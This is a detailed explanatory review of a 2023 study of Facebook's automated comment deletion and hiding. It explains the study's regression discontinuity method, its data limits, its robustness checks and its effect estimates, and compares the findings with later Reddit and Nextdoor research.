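# "Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines": The 2023 Study of Facebook Comment Removals

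## Facebook's comment moderation and the data behind the study

Large social networks use automated moderation, which is software that detects comments that probably break their rules and acts on them without a person deciding each case. Its main purpose is to keep harmful material away from readers, and deleting a comment does this immediately. Deletion could also make people more or less likely to follow the rules afterwards. A user who gets a warning may take more care, and a conversation may stay calmer if a threat is removed early. But people who think a sanction is unfair may respond by breaking more rules.

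In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023) analyzed 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022. They found that people broke the rules less often after Facebook's software deleted one of their comments. Other people in the same thread (all the comments under one post) also broke the rules less often, provided the thread had 20 or fewer comments at the time of the deletion. Hiding a comment, a milder measure that leaves it up but out of most people's sight, had no detectable effect.

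Earlier research on the effects of moderation had mostly studied moderation done by hand, often by the volunteers who run an online community, and had found that it improves behavior. This finding might not apply to software that acts across a whole platform the moment a comment appears.

### One comment's path through the system

Suppose an American user writes a menacing comment under a public Facebook post in July 2022. A classifier, a machine-learning model that sorts content into categories, scores the comment from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning that it is more likely to break Facebook's standard on violence and incitement. Facebook acknowledged in that standard that people often threaten violence without being serious, and said it removes language that incites or facilitates serious violence. The classifier therefore has to distinguish threats from figures of speech, and a comment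 can fall anywhere between the two.

Facebook acts on the score at two thresholds. A comment that scores below the lower threshold appears as usual. Between the two thresholds, Facebook hides the comment, and only viewers who change the default comment setting to "All comments" can see it under the post. The commenter gets no warning and may never notice. Above the higher threshold, Facebook deletes the comment immediately and sends the commenter a warning that it went against policy, with the option to agree or disagree with the decision. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues do not publish the value of either threshold.

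Any further penalty depends on the commenter's record. A user with no recent violation gets only the warning. The paper calls such users first-time offenders, which would include someone with an older violation. A repeat offender, who has one recent violation, also cannot post for 24 hours. Other users see no sign that the comment existed, so its deletion cannot serve as a public example to them.

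Hiding is the step before deletion, so Facebook will normally have hidden a comment that falls just short of deletion. The researchers could therefore compare deletion only with hiding, not with leaving a comment alone.

A comment whose score crosses a threshold is much more likely to be hidden or deleted, but this is not certain, and the statistical method has to allow for that. Facebook may remove a comment that scored below the threshold if users report it, and other automated systems can prevent action against a comment that scored above it. Facebook also enforced the violence standard in other ways, and it enforced other standards, such as the one on hate speech, that the authors left out of the study.

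### Why the authors did not run an experiment

The cleanest test would be a randomized experiment, which Horta Ribeiro describes in *Research Statement*. Each time the software classified a comment as harmful, a coin flip would decide whether to remove it. Only chance would then separate the people who lost a comment from those who kept one, so any later difference between the two groups would come from the removal.

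The authors had three objections to this. Facebook would knowingly leave up comments that could hurt someone. Malicious users could exploit the lottery to get harmful material through. And the company would be experimenting on people who had not consented, which in practice includes both the writers and the readers of the surviving comments.

The first objection is much stronger for an explicit threat than for a borderline remark. Facebook's software already treats two almost identical comments differently when one scores just above a threshold and the other just below it. "Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines" used this difference in treatment to compare what followed comments in each group.

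The study needed such a device because simply comparing everyone who had a comment deleted with everyone who did not would be misleading. The first group contains far more people who habitually write threats. In an invented example, members of that group would normally have five comments removed in a month, and a first deletion cuts that to four. If everyone else averages one, the raw comparison makes deletion look harmful even though it helped.

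Comparing the same people before and after a deletion is not much better. A deletion comes after someone has written something unusually bad, perhaps during a quarrel, and their comments the following week would probably be calmer even if Facebook had done nothing.

Researchers who study human moderators can use another method. In a 2019 study of the Reddit community ChangeMyView, Srinivasan and colleagues relied on the varying and partly random time moderators take to reach a comment. Software acts as soon as the comment appears, so researchers studying it have no such delay to use.

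### What the dataset contains

The data cover public comments and posts in English by adult users in the United States, from 1 June to 31 August 2022. They consist of 412 million comments by 1.3 million people on 1.5 million posts. The researchers worked with de-identified data, analyzed it in aggregate and did not view any individual's records.

From these records, the researchers counted how many comments a person made or a thread received after the comment under study (for individuals, they also counted posts), and how many of those later comments Facebook's systems hid or deleted. Each hiding or deletion is an intervention, and they used the number of later interventions to measure rule-breaking. This measure is indirect because it includes only what Facebook caught and acted on.

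The total of 412 million comments somewhat overstates the evidence on deletion. For each person or thread, the authors picked one comment that scored close to a threshold and used the rest to count what came before and after it. The main comparisons at the deletion threshold still involve large samples, reported as about 192,000 people and 241,000 threads.

About 1.17 million of the 1.5 million threads, and about 850,000 of the 1.3 million people, had at least one comment close enough to the hiding threshold to enter the analysis. These shares would be remarkably high for ordinary conversation, so either the threshold was quite low or the dataset leaned towards heated threads. The authors give the language, dates and nationality of the material but don't explain how the posts were selected, so the shares are a poor guide to Facebook as a whole.

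### How the authors got access

Only Meta, Facebook's parent company, held the scores and the record of deleted comments. Cheng worked at Meta, while Horta Ribeiro and West were at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, where West supervised Horta Ribeiro's doctorate. In the resulting thesis, *Content Moderation in Online Platforms*, Horta Ribeiro (2024) describes the study as a collaboration with Meta.

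The paper's acknowledgements list gifts to West's lab from Facebook, Google and Microsoft, along with Swiss and European public grants. The CV at the end of the thesis lists an $84,000 Facebook fellowship for 2021–2022 and, under Cheng, an internship at Facebook in 2021 and contract research for Meta in 2021–2022.

Collaborations like this are common in research on platforms, and nothing about this one suggests that anyone distorted the results. The findings are not all favorable to the company either, since one of its two measures had no detectable effect on behavior. The study would have been impossible without the collaboration, because the method requires the exact score of each comment and a record of what Facebook then did.

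Meta supplied the data, and Horta Ribeiro states in the thesis that they are unavailable for reproduction. Readers can examine the published estimates and the authors' own tests of the method, but they cannot rerun the analysis with different choices, find out how the posts entered the dataset, or read a sample of the borderline comments to see what kind of remarks the results concern.

### Could outsiders repeat the study in 2026?

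Researchers outside Meta have two routes to Facebook data. One is the Meta Content Library, an archive of public material from Facebook and Instagram. Researchers at accredited universities and non-profit institutes can apply to use it. The tools described in Meta's *Guide to Facebook comments data* let them fetch the comments under a given post from any period since Facebook began, including the summer of 2022.

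The fields for a Facebook comment in Meta's *Data dictionary* include its text, time, language, owner, reactions and replies, but the essential ones are missing. There is no classifier score and no field that marks a comment as hidden. The list also lacks the commenter's age and country, which a researcher would need to rebuild the original sample of American adults.

Another problem is that the library probably lacks comments that Facebook removed as soon as they appeared. It holds only public content, and Meta warns researchers in *Data deletion* that a repeated query will omit anything that no longer meets the visibility requirements.

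The number of comments is a lesser obstacle. According to Meta's *Frequently asked questions*, one researcher can retrieve at most 500,000 records in any seven days, so retrieving 412 million comments would take almost 16 years. A team could share the work or use a smaller sample, but it would still lack Facebook's scores. Outsiders could not substitute scores from their own classifier, because Facebook acted on its own scores and the sharp change in treatment at the threshold would blur or vanish with any others.

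The other route is legal. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 European Union law, requires very large platforms to give researchers data for studying systemic risks in the EU, meaning broad harms that a platform's design or use may cause. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a page from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, distinguishes two kinds of access. Under one, set out in Article 40(12), researchers apply directly to the platform for publicly accessible data, for instance through a content library. This kind of access has the same gap for studying deletions.

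Articles 40(4) to 40(11) go further by providing for "vetted" researchers, whose requests pass through the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, which for Meta is Ireland. The European Commission says in *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025) that its detailed rules open platforms' internal data to research on systemic risks and on the measures platforms take against them. The rules took effect on 29 October 2025. The news agency Agence Europe reported that day in *DSA* (2025) that requests can extend to how platforms' systems operate, including their algorithms.

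Classifier scores and logs of deleted comments are internal data, and automatic deletion of threats is plausibly among the measures the law covers. A vetted researcher therefore has a reasonable case for requesting these records, but access is not guaranteed. The researcher would have to tie the request to a systemic risk in the EU and persuade the regulator that the research requires such sensitive records.

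Even if a request succeeded, researchers probably could not reproduce the 2023 paper. Its data concern Americans, while the law is meant for research on risks in Europe, and a reanalysis would also require Meta to have kept its scores and deleted comments from 2022. A new study of European users under Facebook's current thresholds is more realistic. It could show whether the finding holds elsewhere, but if the results differed, it would be hard to tell whether the country, the year or the original analysis was the reason.

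## How the effect was estimated at the threshold

Suppose Facebook deleted comments that scored above 0.80 (an invented figure, since the real one is unpublished). A comment at 0.801 and a comment at 0.799 would be almost equally likely to break the rules, and similar people would have written them. But Facebook would probably delete the first and only hide the second. If, across many such comments, people whose comments were deleted later broke the rules less often than people whose comments were not, deletion would be the most likely reason.

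Researchers call this a regression discontinuity design. Thistlethwaite and Campbell first used it in 1960 to study whether an award for high test scores affected students' later achievement. They compared students who barely earned the award with students who barely missed it.

### Sharp and fuzzy designs

In the simplest case, called a sharp design, the cutoff alone determines who gets the treatment. Two studies of Wikipedia use this design to examine a tool that flags suspicious edits for volunteer moderators based on a classifier's score. *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* (2020), by TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, covers 23 language editions. The tool flagged an edit "if, and only if" its score exceeded a threshold. The study compared edits whose scores were within 0.03 of a flagging threshold and checked whether another editor undid each one within 48 hours.

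In *How are ML-Based Online Content Moderation Systems Actually Used?*, Wang and Zhu (2022) applied the same design to about four million edits in 17 editions. At the threshold for the most serious flag, the probability that someone would undo an edit jumped by about 3 percentage points. The flag appeared on every edit above the threshold and none below it, so the jump is itself the effect of the flag.

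User reports and other automated systems also affect which comments Facebook deletes, so the probability of deletion rises sharply at the upper threshold, but not from 0 to 1. The regression discontinuity design is therefore fuzzy, and simply comparing comments on either side of the threshold would understate the effect of deletion.

### The formula and an example

The remedy is to divide one jump by another:

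effect of deletion = (Y₊ − Y₋) / (X₊ − X₋)

Here Y₊ and Y₋ are the averages of a later outcome, such as the number of interventions per user, just above and just below the threshold. X₊ and X₋ are the shares of comments that Facebook deleted on each side.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 users each post a comment that scores just below the threshold, and another 1,000 each post one that scores just above it. Facebook deletes 100 of the lower-scoring comments and 700 of the higher-scoring ones, so the probability of deletion rises from 0.10 to 0.70. Over the next week, the users below the threshold have 300 comments hidden or deleted, an average of 0.30 per user, and the users above it have 230, an average of 0.23.

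Crossing the threshold goes with 70 fewer interventions. But it changed what happened to only 600 of the 1,000 comments, so the reduction per deletion is 70 divided by 600, or −0.07 / 0.60 ≈ −0.117 in the formula. The numbers in this example are made up, though the result happens to equal the study's estimate for first-time offenders over seven days.

The result describes only those 600 comments, which Facebook deleted because they crossed the threshold and would otherwise have left hidden. It does not cover the 100 that Facebook would have deleted anyway, which may include the remarks that offended other users most, or the 300 that Facebook did not delete despite their scores. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues chart the actual jump in the probability of deletion for one group of users, but they do not state its size for any group. Readers therefore can't tell precisely what share of borderline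 comments each estimate covers.

The division requires two further assumptions. The first is that crossing the threshold never makes Facebook less likely to delete any comment, which is easy to accept. The second is that crossing it affects later behavior only through deletion. If Facebook also began watching an account more closely once a comment crossed the threshold, the estimate would mix the effects of scrutiny and deletion.

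### Which comments the authors compared

For each thread, the researchers selected the first comment that scored within 0.05 of either threshold, and they dropped threads that had no such comment. They counted what came after it in the same thread as the outcome and kept what came before it for a later check. They analyzed threads with up to 20 comments at that point separately from longer ones because about 80% of threads fell in the shorter group, and they report similar results with cutoffs that put 75% or 85% of threads in that group. They also ran each analysis with and without later comments by the selected comment's author, to see whether other people's behavior changed.

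For each user, they likewise took the first comment within range during the summer and counted that person's activity over the following 7, 14, 21 or 28 days. They analyzed first-time and repeat offenders separately. For repeat offenders, they excluded the 24-hour suspension from the count because users could not post, and so could not break the rules, during that time.

Choosing one comment per person keeps prolific offenders from dominating the results, but a user whose selected comment fell just short of deletion may still have another comment deleted a week later. Over 28 days, the analysis therefore partly compares people whose comments were deleted early with people whose comments were deleted late, which would shrink the measured effect if deletion deters people.

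The analyses of longer periods also include fewer people. The analysis of deletion covers 162,149 first-time offenders at 7 days and only 60,175 at 28 days. The authors do not explain the drop. It probably occurred because users were included only if the three months of data covered the full period before and after the comment.

### Fitting lines on each side

No dataset has enough comments exactly at the threshold, so the study used comments slightly above and below it. Comparing the averages on each side would be misleading, because people whose comments score higher may also break the rules more often in general. Rule-breaking would then be higher on average above the threshold even if deletion did nothing.

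Local linear regression fits a straight line to the data on each side of the threshold and extends both lines to the threshold. The gap between them there is the jump. Two-stage least squares, a standard procedure, then divides the jump in the later outcome by the jump in the probability of deletion.

The distance from the threshold within which comments are compared, called the bandwidth (h), is a matter of judgment. A wide bandwidth includes more comments and reduces noise, but the comments are less alike and a straight line may fit them poorly, which would bias the estimate. A narrow bandwidth reduces that bias but makes the estimate noisier. The study used a formula that picks the bandwidth with the smallest expected squared error, which accounts for both bias and noise. It does not report the bandwidths chosen.

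Within the bandwidth, comments nearer the threshold count for more. With S for the score and t for the threshold, the weight is

1 − |S − t| / h

and comments farther away than h get no weight. If h were 0.04, a comment 0.01 from the threshold would have a weight of 0.75 and a comment 0.03 away would have 0.25, on either side. Plotted against the score, these weights form a triangle.

The formula printed in the paper, and again in Horta Ribeiro's thesis, leaves out the absolute value. Taken literally, it would give a comment 0.03 below the threshold a weight of 1.75, seven times what it should have, and comments farther below would get even more weight. The authors call their weights triangular, which is true only with the absolute value, so the omission is probably a misprint and not a fault in the analysis.

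### Checks on the design

The authors first charted the outcomes and saw jumps where they expected them. The chart for threads with up to 20 comments seems inconsistent with the text. Its axis labels run from 14 to 18 for later comments and from 0.5 to 0.7 for later interventions, but the text gives averages of 27.7 and 1.5 just below the threshold. The authors don't explain this discrepancy, which makes it harder to judge how large the effects on threads are.

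A second worry is that users who knew their comments' scores could reword a threat until it fell just below the threshold. The users just below would then be unusually calculating, and there would be too many comments just below the threshold and too few just above it. The researchers plotted the number of comments at each score and applied the McCrary test, which checks for a sudden change in that number at the threshold. They found none at either threshold. Such manipulation was not very plausible anyway, since users see neither the scores nor the thresholds. However, the test would miss a change in the kind of comment that left the number the same.

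The most informative check is a placebo analysis, which applies the same method to users' earlier behavior. A deletion cannot change what someone did before it, so any apparent effect would mean that the two groups already differed. The authors ran this analysis for all 48 of their main estimates and found no statistically significant difference.

This check is more reassuring for first-time offenders than for repeat offenders. For first-time offenders over seven days, the placebo estimate is 0.013 interventions (95% CI −0.008 to 0.035), which is too small to produce the measured drop of 0.117. For repeat offenders, the seven-day interval is wider, from −0.022 to 0.118, but the estimate suggests that those who lost a comment broke the rules slightly more beforehand, which would make a benefit harder to detect.

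The evidence is weakest for the number of comments that other people post in short threads. Deletion appears to reduce this number by 0.037 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much threads typically vary), but the placebo estimate is −0.030, with an interval from −0.065 to 0.006. Threads that lost a comment may therefore have been slightly quieter already. The matching placebo estimate for rule-breaking by other people is close to zero, at 0.002 standard deviations, so this doubt concerns the number of comments more than rule-breaking.

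Placebo estimates can only reveal differences that existed before the comment appeared, so they would not detect another measure that Facebook applied at the same threshold at that moment.

Finally, the authors varied the bandwidth and found that the results held, but they show this for only four of the 48 estimates. The range they tested is also unclear. The chart runs from 1% below the chosen bandwidth to 1% above it. If that means 1% of the bandwidth, the change is too small to test anything. If it means 0.01 on the score scale, as in the paper's other charts, the change is at least a fifth of the bandwidth, because the data reach only 0.05 from the threshold. Even then, halving or doubling the bandwidth would have been a more demanding test.

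### How much to trust the confidence intervals

The formula used to choose the bandwidth allows some bias in order to reduce noise, which is sensible when the goal is the best single estimate. But a conventional confidence interval accounts only for noise. Calonico, Cattaneo and Titiunik (2014), in *Robust Nonparametric Confidence Intervals for Regression-Discontinuity Designs*, showed that such intervals can therefore miss the true effect more often than they should.

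More data does not fix this, because the formula shrinks the bandwidth too slowly for the bias to become negligible. In Calonico and colleagues' large-sample theory, the bias at the ideal bandwidth is half the standard error, the usual measure of noise. A nominal 95% interval would then contain the true effect about 92% of the time. Coverage can be considerably worse in practice, where researchers have to estimate the bandwidth.

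Their solution is to estimate the bias from the curvature of the data, subtract it, and widen the interval to allow for error in the correction. One simple version keeps the same bandwidth but fits curves where the conventional method fits straight lines. Well before the Facebook study, Calonico, Cattaneo and Titiunik (2015) described *rdrobust*, software that produces corrected intervals for fuzzy designs. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues do not report corrected intervals.

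Nobody can compute the corrected intervals without the data, but a rough calculation shows how much the correction could matter. With triangular weights, the simple version of the correction widens an interval by nearly half. If the published estimates stayed the same and their intervals widened by that much, the intervals for all four estimates of rule-breaking by first-time offenders would still exclude zero. The intervals for the three significant estimates for repeat offenders would include zero, as would those for the two estimates for other people in short threads. The correction would also shift the estimates themselves, in a direction that nobody can determine without the data.

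With 48 estimates and the usual 5% cutoff, two or three would look significant by chance even if neither deletion nor hiding had any effect. The study found 13 significant results, all of them reductions and all for deletion, a pattern very unlike what chance alone would produce.

The authors did not correct for the number of tests, but the published intervals are enough to apply a correction. The Bonferroni method divides the 5% cutoff by the number of tests, 48. Five results remain significant, all for first-time offenders: the four on rule-breaking and the seven-day drop in comments. This method is stricter than necessary here because the estimates overlap heavily (the first 7 days are also part of the 28). The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant, keeps 11 of the 13. It drops the reduction in comments by other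 people in short threads and the 14-day result on rule-breaking by repeat offenders.

The missing bias correction is therefore the more serious omission. Neither gives much reason to doubt that first-time offenders broke the rules less after a deletion. The evidence on repeat offenders and on other people in a thread is more fragile.

### Deletion compared with what?

The study measures only how much deletion adds to hiding, which is a narrower question than whether deletion works. The authors suggest that the effect of deletion compared with doing nothing may be larger, since hiding could already have achieved part of it.

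This is more convincing for threads than for users. Hiding a threat keeps most people from seeing and answering it, which could calm a conversation. But a user who never learns that Facebook hid their comment has little reason to behave differently. The study's test of hiding can't resolve this because it was done at the lower threshold, on comments less likely to break the rule.

The removal, the warning and any suspension all begin at the same threshold, so the design cannot show which of them changes behavior. Comparing first-time with repeat offenders would not isolate the effect of the suspension, because the two groups may respond differently to the same warning.

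The suspension also complicates the results for threads. The study excludes the suspended day from the count for users but makes no similar adjustment for threads. A suspended user cannot return to continue an argument, so the other participants have less to reply to. Some of the calm after a deletion could come from that person's absence, even in the analysis that counts only other people's comments.

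All the estimates apply to comments near the thresholds Facebook used in the summer of 2022. The authors point out that hiding might have a stronger effect at a different threshold. The same uncertainty applies to deletion, since someone whose explicit threat scored far above the threshold might react to its deletion quite differently from someone whose comment only just crossed it.

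## What happened after comments were deleted or hidden

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues made 24 estimates of the effects of deleting comments and 24 of the effects of hiding them. Thirteen of the estimates for deletion were statistically significant, and none of those for hiding were. The table gives every estimate for deletion, along with the effect of hiding on later interventions. "Short" threads had 20 or fewer comments before the one under study, and "long" threads had more.

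| Group | Deletion: later comments | Deletion: later interventions | Hiding: later interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short threads, everyone | −13.16 (−21.23 to −5.10)* | −0.946 (−1.59 to −0.299)* | 0.023 (−0.096 to 0.142) |
| Short threads, other people | −7.41 (−13.39 to −1.42)* | −0.876 (−1.53 to −0.218)* | 0.049 (−0.065 to 0.163) |
| Long threads, everyone | 43.22 (−82.98 to 169.41) | 2.27 (−3.02 to 7.56) | 0.285 (−0.492 to 1.06) |
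| Long threads, other people | −34.03 (−183.04 to 114.97) | 1.39 (−3.97 to 6.74) | 0.241 (−0.492 to 0.974) |
| First-time offenders, 7 days | −4.55 (−6.00 to −3.11)* | −0.117 (−0.151 to −0.084)* | 0.007 (−0.011 to 0.026) |
| First-time offenders, 14 days | −5.72 (−9.25 to −2.19)* | −0.144 (−0.197 to −0.090)* | 0.005 (−0.015 to 0.025) |
| First-time offenders, 21 days | −3.95 (−9.38 to 1.48) | −0.196 (−0.270 to −0.123)* | 0.018 (−0.015 to 0.050) |
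| First-time offenders, 28 days | −1.99 (−10.12 to 6.14) | −0.192 (−0.291 to −0.092)* | 0.032 (−0.007 to 0.071) |
| Repeat offenders, 7 days | −3.37 (−8.35 to 1.61) | −0.107 (−0.187 to −0.027)* | −0.002 (−0.034 to 0.029) |
| Repeat offenders, 14 days | −6.11 (−14.02 to 1.81) | −0.155 (−0.281 to −0.029)* | 0.017 (−0.025 to 0.059) |
| Repeat offenders, 21 days | −11.07 (−31.95 to 9.81) | −0.166 (−0.344 to 0.012) | 0.013 (−0.066 to 0.092) |
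| Repeat offenders, 28 days | −9.84 (−42.03 to 22.34) | −0.277 (−0.483 to −0.072)* | 0.000 (−0.113 to 0.113) |

Each cell gives the average change per thread or per user, with the 95% CI in parentheses. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result. The rows for "other people" leave out later comments by the author of the comment under study.

### Threads

In short threads, deletion led to 13.16 fewer later comments and 0.946 fewer later interventions. Threads whose selected comment scored just below the deletion threshold later received 27.7 comments and 1.5 interventions on average, so deletion cut later comments by almost half and interventions by about 60%. The 60% figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 20% to slightly over 100%. It also depends on the average of 1.5 being right, because the paper's chart shows a lower level, from which a drop of 0.946 would be impossible.

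Threads received an average of 28 later comments, but the published effect sizes imply a standard deviation of about 190. A few very busy threads must account for much of that average, and most threads probably received far fewer comments. Deletion may have worked mainly by stopping some threads from growing very large, but the paper doesn't report the medians or distributions needed to check this.

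People other than the author of the deleted comment accounted for part of the reduction, writing 7.41 fewer comments and having 0.876 fewer interventions. Comparison with the figures for everyone suggests that the author accounts for over 40% of the reduction in comments but less than a tenth of the reduction in interventions. This is surprising because the author had just written something close to a threat, but the intervals are so wide that the result may be due to chance.

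The paper concludes that deletion discouraged other users from posting rule-breaking comments, but the figures it cites there cover comments of any kind. The relevant evidence is the drop in interventions, which is statistically significant by the usual standard but might not be with corrected confidence intervals.

The estimates for long threads are too imprecise to show whether deletion works differently there than in short ones. The estimated effect of deletion is 43 more comments when everyone is counted and 34 fewer when the original author is excluded. The interval for interventions easily includes the reduction found in short threads. The results for short and long threads are further apart when measured in standard deviations, and by a rough calculation the difference is right at the edge of significance. The authors suggest that a single comment matters less in a long thread because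 participants are less likely to see it. They also note that they had fewer long threads to study, about 50,000 compared with 190,000 short ones.

### First-time and repeat offenders

In the week after a deletion, first-time offenders wrote 4.55 fewer comments and had 0.117 fewer interventions. Users just below the threshold averaged 13 comments and 0.23 interventions, so comments fell by about a third and interventions by about half.

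The absolute numbers are small because most people in this group had no further interventions anyway. Users just below the threshold averaged 0.23 interventions that week, so at least 77% of them had none. Facebook had to delete about nine comments to prevent one intervention over the following week, or about five to prevent one over 28 days.

The reduction in interventions grew to 0.144 after 14 days and 0.196 after 21, and was 0.192 after 28. The reduction in comments was 5.72 after 14 days, then shrank to 3.95 after 21 and 1.99 after 28 and was no longer significant.

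For repeat offenders, interventions fell significantly over 7, 14 and 28 days but not over 21. The 21-day estimate is in line with the others and its interval only just includes zero, so nothing special seems to have happened in the third week. (The paper's text gives −0.078 as the upper end of the 28-day interval, but its table gives −0.072, which is probably right because it makes the interval symmetrical.) The paper doesn't report averages for repeat offenders, so readers can't convert these reductions into percentages.

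The paper also reports that deletion reduced the number of comments by repeat offenders, but none of the four estimates is significant. From 14 days on, the estimated drops are larger than those for first-time offenders. However, with fewer than 30,000 people in the group, the intervals are too wide to tell whether these users commented less or kept commenting as before.

### Hiding

A non-significant result can mean that there was no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. For hiding, the samples were large enough to rule out an effect close to that of deletion, at least in short threads and among first-time offenders. The seven-day analysis included about 723,000 first-time offenders, and its confidence interval allows a reduction of at most 0.011 interventions, less than a tenth of the effect of deletion. Even if a bias correction made the interval 50% wider, the limit would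 be only about 0.02.

In short threads, hiding could have reduced interventions by at most 0.096, based on the interval for its effect, compared with an estimated reduction of 0.946 for deletion. Hiding could have reduced later comments in these threads by at most 1.93, compared with an estimated 13.16 for deletion.

### Did people follow the rules more, or just write less?

According to the paper's title, automated moderation increases adherence to community guidelines, but fewer interventions are not quite the same as greater adherence. Someone who stops commenting has no interventions, and the study's selection rules don't exclude such people. The share of a person's comments that break the rules would be a better measure of adherence.

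The authors don't report that share, but their averages allow a rough calculation for first-time offenders over seven days:

- without deletion: 0.23 / 13 ≈ 1.8 interventions per 100 comments
- with deletion: (0.23 − 0.117) / (13 − 4.55) ≈ 1.3 per 100

In short threads, the same calculation gives a fall from about 5.4 to 3.8 per 100.

Adherence therefore probably improved, but by less than the drop in interventions suggests. If the remaining comments had broken the rules at the old rate, first-time offenders would have had about 0.15 interventions instead of 0.23 because they wrote less. By this estimate, writing less explains about two thirds of the reduction, and about three quarters in short threads.

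These rates have no confidence intervals, and nobody can calculate them without the data. If the true drop in interventions was at the small end of its published interval and the true drop in comments was at the large end, the rate would have risen slightly, to about 2.1 per 100. That combination is unlikely, because people who write less usually have fewer interventions too, but it is not certain that the rate fell. The averages just below the threshold also include some users whose comments Facebook deleted anyway, which makes the calculation rougher.

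The average rate could also fall without anyone becoming more careful. In a hypothetical example, one user writes ten harmless comments a week and another writes ten, of which Facebook removes two. Together they have 10 interventions per 100 comments. If a deletion makes the second user write only five comments a week, of which Facebook removes one, the combined rate falls to 6.7 per 100, even though each user's own rate stays the same.

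Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, addressed this problem more directly, using 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit. They measured the rate of later removals rather than the number, because three removals in six posts are very different from three in 300. They also measured whether each user posted much less than before, and gave high compliance scores only to users who neither withdrew nor kept having posts removed. By that standard, a Facebook user who stopped commenting because of a deletion would not count as compliant.

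### How long did the effect last?

The authors describe the effect on rule-breaking as "long-lasting", and Horta Ribeiro repeats the phrase in the 2024 thesis. The authors base this on the estimate for first-time offenders, which did not shrink over longer follow-up periods. But each estimate covers the whole period since the selected comment, so the 28-day figure includes the first week.

About 60% of the 28-day reduction came in that first week, and the last three weeks together added only 0.075 interventions. If the reduction had continued at the first week's rate, it would have reached about 0.47 after 28 days, rather than the estimated 0.192. The interval for the 28-day reduction runs from 0.092 to 0.291, so the data are compatible with no further reduction after the first week.

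The results suggest that users did not make up for a week with fewer violations by breaking the rules more often later. "Long-lasting" is fair in that sense, but it does not mean users kept behaving better than usual week after week.

The four estimates are nearly constant when measured in standard deviations, ranging from −0.103 to −0.118, which may be why the authors call the effect "largely stable". But the standard deviation grows as interventions accumulate, so similar estimates in these units do not imply a constant weekly effect.

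The comparison between the 7-day and 28-day results is imperfect because the 28-day analysis covers far fewer people, and the two groups may differ. Later deletions in the comparison group would also make the effect appear to fade faster than it did. A better test would follow the same people throughout and estimate the effect for each week separately.

The evidence that users went back to commenting as much as before is weaker. It rests mainly on the 28-day estimate of 1.99 fewer comments, with an interval from −10.12 to 6.14. That interval is consistent with a full recovery, but also with a drop twice as large as the one in the first week.

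The placebo analysis gives another reason to doubt the recovery. In the 28 days before the selected comment, it finds 3.68 more comments among users whose comment Facebook was about to delete. This difference is not significant, but if it was real and would have continued, the true effect of deletion over 28 days was closer to −5.7 comments. That is almost identical to the 14-day estimate, so there would have been no recovery.

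### What the count of interventions misses

All the findings on rule-breaking depend on what Facebook detected. Facebook (2019) acknowledged that harmful content sometimes reaches people mainly because nobody detects or reports it. For that reason the company prefers to measure prevalence, which Meta's *Sharing results* describes as an estimate of the percentage of times people see violating content. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* calls prevalence the company's most important metric. The study's outcome is closer to the metric described in Meta's *Content actioned*, which is the number of items on which the company took action.

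The main worry is that some users may have evaded the classifier. Warned users learn that a comment went too far, and some may misspell the next threat or word it indirectly. If the classifier misses the new version, their behavior appears to have improved in the study. After adjusting for first-time offenders writing less, the remaining improvement in the first week would disappear if about a quarter of the comments that Facebook would previously have caught now went undetected. Evasion would also fit the lack of any effect from hiding, since users whose comments were hidden received no warning.

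Other people in short threads also had fewer interventions, even though they saw no sign of the deletion and had no new reason to disguise what they wrote. This suggests that evasion isn't the whole explanation, but the result is one of the more fragile ones.

Classifiers also flag comments that don't break the rules. Someone who stops joking about "killing" a friend for being late may have fewer comments hidden or deleted, even though they never broke the rule. Because hiding and deletion count equally, a user who moved from explicit threats to milder hostility could show no improvement.

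Some researchers have used measures that do not depend on enforcement. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) measured both comment removals and swearing on ChangeMyView. After moderators removed a comment, the share of the author's comments that were removed for breaking the rules fell immediately, and the researchers attributed this to the first removal. They found no significant effect on swearing. Swearing is a poor stand-in for rule-breaking, and the two analyses covered only 775 and 1,139 removals, so the improvement may still have been real. Users who had lost a comment also left the community somewhat more often than other members, and people who have left cannot have further comments removed.

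*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) also found no effect of hiding content on users' behavior in two trials on the neighborhood network Nextdoor. It counted content that other members reported or that a classifier scored as offensive. User reports can catch disguised threats that software misses, but people also report comments they merely dislike.

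Meta could run a stricter check by having reviewers judge a random sample of later comments from users on each side of the threshold, without telling them whose comments Facebook had deleted. The reviewers would catch many of the disguised threats and discount the jokes, and the share of violations in each sample would measure adherence directly.

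## Why deletion and hiding differed, and what platforms can conclude

Unlike hiding, deletion removes a comment from everyone's view and comes with a warning. Either difference could explain why only deletion changed behavior.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point instead to the thresholds. Facebook hides milder comments than it deletes, and they suggest that hiding might have more effect at a higher score threshold. That could be true for threads, because a vicious comment gives other people more to react to, but commenters would still not know that Facebook had hidden their comments.

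### The missing warning

Grüning and Katsaros argue that the 2023 paper omitted the simplest explanation, that people learn when their comment is deleted but not when it is hidden. The results for first-time offenders fit this explanation well, since a warning was their only penalty.

Grüning and Katsaros base their argument partly on two randomized trials on Nextdoor, where people join under their real names and talk to their neighbors. Each trial involved 100,000 members, half of whom had offensive content hidden from them.

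In the first trial, in 2022, Nextdoor hid a comment if a member had reported it as hurtful or harmful and a classifier predicted that moderators would vote to remove it. As on Facebook, members could switch to "All Comments", but they rarely did. Views of offensive comments fell by only 12%, probably because many people had already read a comment by the time someone reported it.

In the second trial, which began in November 2023, Nextdoor scored posts and comments almost immediately, without waiting for reports. It used Perspective, a free Google tool that rates toxicity from 0 to 1, and hid anything that scored 0.70 or more. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Members with the filter did not write less offensive content than members without it in either trial.

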